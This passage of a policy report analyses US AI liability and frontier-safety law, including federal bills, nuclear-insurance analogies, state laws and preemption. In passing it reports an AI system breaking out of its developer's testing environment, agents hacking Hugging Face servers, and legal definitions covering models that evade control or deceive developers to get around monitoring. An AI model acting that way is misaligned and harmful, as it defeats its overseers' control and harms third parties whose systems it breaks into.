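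AI developers have been slow to test whether Section 230 covers generative AI. Character Technologies did not rely on it when asking a judge to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit. OpenAI did not use it against the Georgia radio host who sued over a false ChatGPT answer, but listed it among its defenses in the Raine case in November 2025. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) write in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that people generally accept that the statute does not cover companies providing generative AI. That seems the most likely outcome for text a model composes, but it seems no federal appeals court had decided the question by early December 2026.

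### The First Amendment defense

The First Amendment can limit damages as well as regulation, because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power. Defamation and speech that helps carry out a crime are partly outside its protection. The leading case on instructions is *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), about a manual for contract killers that a murderer followed to kill three people. The appeals court let the victims' families sue, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. AI developers are unlikely to concede anything similar. Henderson and colleagues conclude that aiding-and-abetting claims would fail in all but the most extreme AI cases, since general knowledge that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice is probably not enough for liability.

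Negligence and product claims do not require proof of intent, but developers can answer that such claims punish them for speech. A judge may separate a product's design from the ideas it expresses, as in the Garcia case. Arguing that the words are the company's own protected speech also conflicts with a claim to Section 230 immunity, which covers only content provided by someone else. Even if Congress repealed Section 230, developers could still raise the First Amendment against a new federal liability law.

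### The federal liability bills

None of the main federal proposals to make AI companies easier to sue had become law by early December 2026:

| Proposal | Who could sue | Whom | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (2023) | Anyone with a claim under existing law | Online services that use or provide generative AI | Whatever existing law allowed |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Injured parties, the US attorney general and state attorneys general | Developers and some deployers | Defective or unreasonably dangerous products, missing warnings, broken warranties |
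| AI Agent Accountability Act (2026) | Hacking victims, the US attorney general and state attorneys general | Operators and developers of AI agents | Hacking by agents |
| CLAIM Act (2026 draft) | People harmed by AI agents | Developers | Harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the first of these bills in June 2023. It would have removed a possible defense without creating a new right to sue. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. It covered any claim whose underlying conduct "involves" generative AI. This wording was so broad that a social network offering an AI writing tool might have lost its immunity for a defamatory post, even if the user had written the defamatory part.

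Hawley and Richard Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, settling an issue still open in state courts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* lists who could sue. Plaintiffs who allege a defective design would have to show a feasible alternative, as many states already require, but could use circumstantial evidence, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says the strict liability provision would apply even if the developer had used "all possible care", except when a substantial modification caused the harm.

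The bill would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Developers are moving the risk of liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, regardless of when the harm happened, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The hospital attacked in October 2024 could therefore try to sue under it if the filing deadline had not passed, but it would have to prove a defect.

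The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, addresses a narrower problem. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, lets victims with at least $5,000 in losses sue, but it generally requires intentional access. A company whose agent broke into a server without the company's knowledge did not have that intent. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would cover operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. This wording is odd because recklessness is a state of mind, which a court would presumably have to look for in the operator. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not install reasonable safeguards. Attorneys general could also ask a court to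 stop the conduct.

OpenAI might be liable on both grounds for the Hugging Face attack, since it built and ran the agents. The hospital's position is less clear, because its attackers used the model deliberately and the bill might not apply if the model only wrote code that the criminals then ran.

Representative Lori Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a draft on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue developers, and *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that reasonable care would be no defense. The draft comes closest to the strict liability that Gabriel Weil supports. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told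 Congress in September that liability for creators was the best guarantee of safety, but he and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, want to rely on existing law. The gap Weil describes is a problem for that position.

Strict liability would not settle how to divide damages among the parties responsible. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model using rented cloud servers. If the agent harms another company, the model's developer, the cloud provider, the business and the employee who gave the agent its task might all share responsibility. The CLAIM Act focuses on developers, which would give the victim an obvious defendant, but the developer of an open model may have had no contact with the business and no way to stop its agent.

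Republicans do not agree on liability either. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would repeal Section 230 after two years and let people sue developers for financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). That would help the hospital overcome the rule against recovering purely financial losses. The Fulcrum, by contrast, summarizes a federal policy framework that would not hold developers liable for third parties' misuse of their tools.

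The bills pending in December 2026 will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI legislation, but President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

### What Congress did for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act shows what Congress can do about an industry whose worst accident could cost more than any company can pay. In 1957 insurers would cover only $60 million per nuclear plant, and companies were reluctant to build reactors with so little coverage. Congress added $500 million of federal money and capped liability at the total.

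The industry has since taken over most of the cost. In 2024 the operator of a large nuclear reactor had to carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident cost more, every operator in the country would owe up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, payable over several years. With about 95 reactors in the pool, the insurance and these payments together came to a little over $16 billion. Liability stops there, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978.

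Federal courts can hear all the claims from a nuclear accident together, and they mostly apply state tort law. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an accident extraordinary, operators give up certain defenses, including the defense that they were careful. The commission did not declare the 1979 Three Mile Island accident extraordinary. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but courts rejected claims that the radiation had made people ill because the plaintiffs had not proved it.

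Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a congressional event in October 2026 discussed AI insurance on this model. In the earlier example, where a developer worth $5 billion caused $50 billion of harm, ten developers that each owed up to $5 billion after any member's accident could cover the whole loss. But the careless developer would owe no more than its nine careful rivals. The nuclear pool has the same weakness, and Congress addresses it through safety law, under which the commission licenses reactors and can shut them down. Reactor operators also set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island, partly because one company's accident could hurt them all.

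An AI pool would be harder to run than the nuclear one, because the locations and operators of reactors are known, while victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Congress would have to decide which developers belong to the pool, perhaps with a compute threshold, and whether a company that publishes its model's weights stays responsible for copies it cannot control. It would also have to set the liability cap high enough that developers could not ignore most of the harm a model might do.

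## The bills Congress considered and did not pass

Some members of the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) wanted the federal government to be able to refuse licenses for frontier AI, as it can for nuclear reactors. Others proposed milder laws on testing and disclosure. None of the main proposals reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

### Proposals of 2023 and 2024

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for AI legislation. It proposed an independent oversight body that would license, and could audit, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 or systems for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The framework set no compute threshold, fine or deadline, and the senators did not turn it into a bill during that Congress.

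Five other senators, led by Republican Mitt Romney and Democrat Jack Reed, wrote a full bill. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill covered models that were available to American users, trained with more than 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. Developers would have had to follow security and red-teaming standards, test each model with an evaluation the office designed, and submit the results before release.

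The evaluation would have compared a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat with and without the model. If the office found that the model added a risk to national security that the developer had not sufficiently reduced, it could have prohibited the release. Reviews would have taken up to 90 days, and developers could have appealed to the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

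This would have been enough to stop the imaginary company's hacking model, which used twice the threshold amount of compute and posed a cyber risk. However, the bill did not expressly require a developer to wait while the office reviewed a model, and left the timing to later regulations.

Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer proposed the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023. It would have required the FTC to decide what developers had to publish or report about their models, including training data sources, computing power used and safety test results. Its threshold for coverage was 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs. The leading chatbots of 2024 would easily have met it, although almost none reached the Commerce Department's reporting threshold. The bill included no power to delay a release.

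The Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored a bill on testing and certification for high-risk uses of AI. As introduced in November 2023, it would have required companies to assess the risks of AI systems used in areas such as critical infrastructure and criminal justice, and to certify that the systems met federal standards. Companies using AI for decisions about housing, jobs or credit would have had to file transparency reports. The bill shared a limitation of existing sector law, because most of its duties would not have applied to a developer whose general-purpose model had no declared use.

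The remaining proposals, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law. They would have kept its testing voluntary, so they would have placed no new duties on developers. But they would have made it harder for the Commerce Department to rename the institute and change its priorities, as it did in 2025.

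| Proposal | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Furthest stage by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | New independent body | Not specified | Published outline |
| S. 5616 | New Commerce Department office | $1 million a day; ten years in prison for releasing a prohibited model | Introduction on 19 December 2024 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | FTC | Fines for breaking an FTC rule | Introduction |
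| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Commerce Department | $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction | Senate committee approval |
| AI Safety Institute bills | None | None | Committee approval in both houses |

The bills that got furthest asked least of frontier developers.

### The Senate roadmap and the House task force

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer ran a separate working group with one other Democrat and two Republicans. It held nine closed forums with company executives, academics and civil society groups, and published a roadmap in May 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, the roadmap identified areas of consensus on eight subjects, including elections, the workforce and safeguards against AI risks.

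The roadmap, which followed almost a year of work by the working group, contained no bill. Its most concrete recommendation was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research and development. On frontier safety, the working group asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, a question the licensing proposals had tried to answer.

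The House leadership appointed a task force of 24 members in February 2024, with Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chairs. Its December report had 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The task force wanted lawmakers to ask, before proposing a law, whether AI had created a new problem or whether existing law already dealt with it. This test would avoid duplicate rules and fits the task force's preference for sector regulators and incremental change.

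The 15 chapters of the task force's report covered subjects such as health care, agriculture, energy use and copyright. None dealt specifically with the safety of frontier models, though the chapters on national security and open models touched on it. The task force saw little evidence so far for restricting open models. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon would pass the task force's novelty test, but no sector regulator would be responsible for it.

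Both co-chairs later supported more than incremental change. In July 2026, 19 months after the report, Obernolte introduced a bill to regulate frontier developers directly, and Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

### From the 2025 testing bill to the FRONTIER Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced an actual bill in September 2025. The database AGORA, in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), summarizes it as giving the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program that offers standardized and classified testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that developers above a compute threshold would have to take part before they could sell their models. The bill set no score that a model had to reach, so it demanded less than S. 5616, whose review office could have prohibited a release.

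On 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed his voluntary testing order, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a much broader proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main duties for frontier developers, including transparency, reporting of critical safety incidents, whistleblower protection and checks by independent verification organizations. The draft also covered AI literacy, workforce training and international standards, and would have blocked some state AI laws for three years.

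The public seemed ready for legislation of this kind. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But wanting more regulation did not mean supporting this draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little against the dangers of advanced AI.

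Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced the frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Four more members joined them, two from each party. One was the Republican Erin Houchin, who noted in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. She argued that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

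### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill divides developers into three tiers by compute, revenue and spending. The revenue and spending thresholds apply to the previous three years, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
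| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the Commerce Department; report on the risks of internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

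The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, while the licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the company at least every six months. Most of the promises that companies made in 2023 and 2024 included neither check.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also address some of the objections to the White House accord's audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and a developer could not make payment depend on the results. Auditors would need a license from a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, who would have to revoke it if, for example, the auditor lost its independence from the industry. Developers would still choose and pay their auditors.

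The standard that verifiers would apply is more lenient than it sounds. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the probability and size of its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $20 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass. The definition does not take into account whether the people who benefit are the ones who would suffer the disaster.

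Incident reporting is the clearest improvement on the law of 2024. A developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control, even though the company was testing an unreleased model. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

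The duty to publish a report with each new model has a gap like the one in Executive Order 14110. The report must include the results of catastrophic-risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework, but a company in the lowest tier does not need a framework, so it might have no assessments to publish. If the imaginary company had spent less than $1 billion on AI, it might have released its hacking model with a report that listed the supported languages and intended uses but did not mention hacking. It would still have been prohibited from knowingly making a misleading statement about the subjects the report has to cover.

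The Commerce Secretary's power to stop a model would apply to all three tiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and that the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

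To use this power, the Secretary would have to find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would also have to involve certain conduct, such as the model helping with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software might well qualify, but the theft of one hospital's patient records would not be enough.

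The section also makes such an order the only way any federal official can restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The export controls on Anthropic's models give companies a reason to want this clause. It may not protect them fully, because officials could cite a different ground, such as the ordinary purposes of export law.

The bill's rule for revising its thresholds is harder to defend. The under secretary would review them every two years and could raise but not lower them. Small models have repeatedly caught up with larger ones, so a dangerous ability may one day appear in a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. Commerce would then have to ask Congress for a new statute. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the Republican Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, as saying the bill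 covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models," and thresholds that can only rise help keep its coverage that narrow.

### The November 2026 rewrite and the new majorities

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The bill was still pending on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 17 September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

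Democrats won both houses in the November elections, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. On 19 November, Trahan published the outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. According to Politico's account, which Lau and colleagues summarize, her version would widen the duty to report incidents and leave stricter state laws in place. It would also impose disclosure duties and audits on developers that practiced recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new AI with little human work. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

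The new Congress will have several rival plans, which differ most over who may stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Commerce Secretary. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill with nearly the same definition of catastrophe, but under that bill the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would better protect developers from political pressure, but officials would need to persuade a judge while the danger was growing.

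The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. Crowell & Moring describe it as barring the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until Congress has established a federal agency to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and the capacity to enter secured systems without permission. Some models on the market in 2026 arguably meet parts of that definition already, so the bill's scope would depend heavily on how many of the criteria a model had to satisfy.

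A Democratic majority cannot pass any of these bills alone. It would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, the Senate's method of delaying a vote. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both houses, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted.

Congress enacted no safety or disclosure law for frontier models between the November elections and early December. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The annual defense bill was the most likely way to pass an AI measure before the session ended, but the provisions members were trying to add to it concerned chip exports.

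### Five explanations for inaction

Senate and House committees approved the AI Safety Institute bills in 2024, but neither house held a final vote on them. The same thing happened in the House in the summer of 2026. In both years the decision lay with party leaders, who control which bills reach the floor. AI also falls under many committees, whose leaders protect their jurisdiction. This can slow a bill down, but it does not explain why bills that committees had approved never got a final vote. In November 2026 some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against creating a select panel on AI, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

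The election calendar explains the failure of S. 5616 better than that of any other proposal. Its sponsors introduced it 15 days before the 118th Congress ended, when it had no chance of passing. But Eshoo and Beyer introduced their bill a full year before that Congress ended, and leaders found time in election years for bills they considered urgent. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, about seven weeks after members introduced the first version. In September 2026, in the same week that Saxena counted the stalled AI bills, the House passed a bill on the energy costs of data centers.

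The number of organizations lobbying on AI grew from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also changed his position. He told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee in May 2023 that he favored a licensing agency, but two years later told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Lobbying cannot explain the failure of the AI Safety Institute bills, because OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organizations asked Congress in October 2024 to pass them. Lobbying seems more likely to have weakened the stricter proposals than to have blocked all legislation, though much of it happens in private and the public record would not show its full effect.

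Opponents of regulation often argue that new rules would help China overtake the United States. The Congressional Research Service reports this argument and notes that other analysts call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. The sponsors of S. 5616 used the same concern to argue for a law. They put "American Dominance" in its title and wrote that the government should address extreme risks while helping domestic companies keep their advantage over foreign adversaries. Concern about China therefore did not determine whether Congress acted in 2024. It probably mattered more from 2025, when the Trump administration cited it as a reason to avoid what Vice President JD Vance called "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". A president who holds that view can veto a bill, whereas the president in 2023 and 2024 was asking Congress to act.

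Disagreement over which risks to address seems to best explain why these bills failed in those two years. S. 5616 would have prohibited its review office from requiring tests for anything except weapons and cyber threats. Thune and Klobuchar were concerned with decisions about people's jobs, credit and treatment by the police, and Eshoo and Beyer partly with copyright owners who wanted to know whether developers had used their work. Each bill addressed a real problem, but a supporter of one had little reason to spend effort on another. The AI Safety Institute bills avoided the disagreement by requiring nothing of companies, but they gave party leaders little reason to hurry.

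By 2026 this disagreement had narrowed. Legislative proposals from Obernolte and Trahan, Anthropic and several others all aimed to prevent mass casualties, major cyberattacks and models escaping control, and that summer's incidents had made those dangers less hypothetical. Members who now agreed on the danger still disagreed over who should be able to stop a model and whether federal law should override stricter state laws.

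## State laws and the fight over federal preemption

At the end of 2024, no state had a safety law for frontier models in force, so Congress had little state law to override. California's governor had vetoed the most ambitious bill three months earlier. Colorado had passed a law on AI discrimination and California had passed one on training data, but neither had taken effect.

### California's SB 1047 and the veto

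State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

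The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, and identity checks by cloud providers on customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The state attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation, and asked a court to stop the conduct. SB 1047 had every part of a safety law except a license requirement. The attorney general might have used it to block the imaginary company's hacking model, but not in October 2024, because the bill would not have taken effect before January 2025.

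Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the part of his message that CSIS quotes, he warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how a model was used, so a large model answering routine questions would have faced the same strict rules as one making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence and commissioned a report from academic experts. He did not say that states should leave the subject to Congress, although OpenAI had made that argument against the bill.

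Wiener replied that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions while Congress was paralyzed, and that voluntary commitments could not be enforced. The objection about size is also weak, because it supports adding small models to the law rather than leaving out the large ones. The objection about use does not cover dangers that arise before any customer has the model, such as theft of the weights.

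Newsom's later conduct suggests that size was not his main concern. A year after the veto, he signed Wiener's SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the vetoed bill and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. But it has no ban on risky releases, no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no duties for cloud providers.

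### Two laws waiting to take effect

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, would have required developers and users of AI systems that influence decisions on jobs, loans, housing or health care to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Like federal sector law, it would mostly not have applied to a general-purpose model with no declared use. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but Colorado postponed it and then replaced it before it came into force. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

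California's training-data law, AB 2013, applies to frontier developers. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a developer must publish documentation about its training data before making a generative AI system available to Californians. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026, covers systems released since January 2022 and does not include testing.

### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

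| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Models covered | more than 10^26 operations | the same | the same |
| Who has the full duties | developers with revenue above $500 million | the same | the same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
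| Outside audit | optional | optional | every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |

In early December 2026, then, only California's law was in force.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires any developer above the compute threshold to publish a short report with each new model, including its release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and may not make false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments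 for each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must tell the state about risks from models they use internally.

The duty to follow the framework gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but a company can still change them. SB 53 only requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, several weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

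New York's act was stricter when it passed in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that its developer judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original penalties as up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended act resembles California's and puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge. It also requires large developers to file disclosure statements and pay the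 office's costs, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

Illinois went further than the other two on audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to meet the same financial independence rules as in the FRONTIER Act, and developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It is the strictest of the three laws. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), it passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0.

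### What the state laws leave out

Of the five parts of a safety law, the state laws clearly include only incident reporting. They require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, but each company designs its own tests and sets its own limits. No state official can refuse permission for a release or order a recall. Illinois comes closest to requiring a license, because a large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. But the statement lists owners, offices and contacts, and the state does not judge whether the model is safe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

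In both California and Illinois, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold and conceals an incident breaks the law, but neither statute sets a fine for the violation.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only harm that meets the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act and that results from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If criminals direct the imaginary company's model while it writes their attack code, the harm, however large, probably falls outside the definition. The company could therefore comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about hacking by human users.

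California's law may not have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines incidents more broadly on these points.

None of the three laws compensates victims. The Illinois act expressly creates no right for them to sue, and only the attorney general can seek California's penalties. The California and Illinois laws do not change existing remedies, so the hospital would still have to rely on state tort law.

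It is uncertain how many developers these laws cover. CSIS, using Epoch AI's May 2026 count of three models above 10^26 operations, concluded that California's threshold would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because most leading developers do not publish their training compute. California and Illinois also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, while the 2024 federal reporting proposal left open whether to include them.

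### Kinds of preemption

Suppose Congress passed a law that gave developers 15 days to report an incident and did not mention audits. What happened to Illinois's 72-hour deadline and yearly audit would depend on the kind of preemption:

| Kind | How it works | Effect on Illinois's law |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | States may not require more than federal law does | Illinois could enforce neither rule |
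| Floor | States may require more, but not less | Both rules would stand |
| Conflict | Courts set aside only state rules that clash with federal law | Both would probably stand, since a company that reports in three days also meets a 15-day deadline |
| Moratorium | States may not regulate the subject for a fixed period | Illinois could enforce neither rule until the period ended, even if Congress had set no rules of its own |

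The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states can set a higher one. Conflict preemption is the hardest kind of preemption to predict. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a suit by a woman who said her car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices. If Congress had considered audits and deliberately left the choice to developers, a court might block Illinois's audit requirement for the same reason. Moratoriums can last beyond their original end dates. Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years in 1998, kept extending the ban, and made it permanent in 2016.

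### From the ten-year moratorium to Executive Order 14365

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them. Senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise on a five-year ban had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it.

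President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with AI laws the administration considers "onerous" also cannot receive federal broadband money that is not needed for building networks. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month anyway.

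An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. The Constitution gives itself, federal laws and treaties priority over state law. An order can override state law only if it uses a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and Congress has not given the president power to cancel state AI laws. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, made this point four days after the signing. A federal regulation can preempt state law, but only because a statute authorizes the agency to issue it.

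The task force therefore has to persuade judges on other grounds. It can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of those pigs lived in other states. The argument that disclosure laws compel speech may be stronger, because in September 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to disclose safety frameworks is easier to defend because the frameworks concern a company's own precautions, though they also require judgments about risk.

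The condition on broadband money has a similar weakness, since an agency generally needs authority from Congress to attach new conditions to a grant. The Senate had voted against a version of this condition five months earlier, which makes it harder to argue that Congress intended the president to impose it.

In July 2026 the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement based on conflict preemption, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement is only guidance, so a court would have to find an actual conflict for a state law to be preempted. The FTC Act forbids deceiving consumers, and a lender can check its software for discrimination without deceiving anyone, so a general conflict seems unlikely. xAI and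 the Justice Department had sued over Colorado's original act, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled.

### From a freeze to a federal floor

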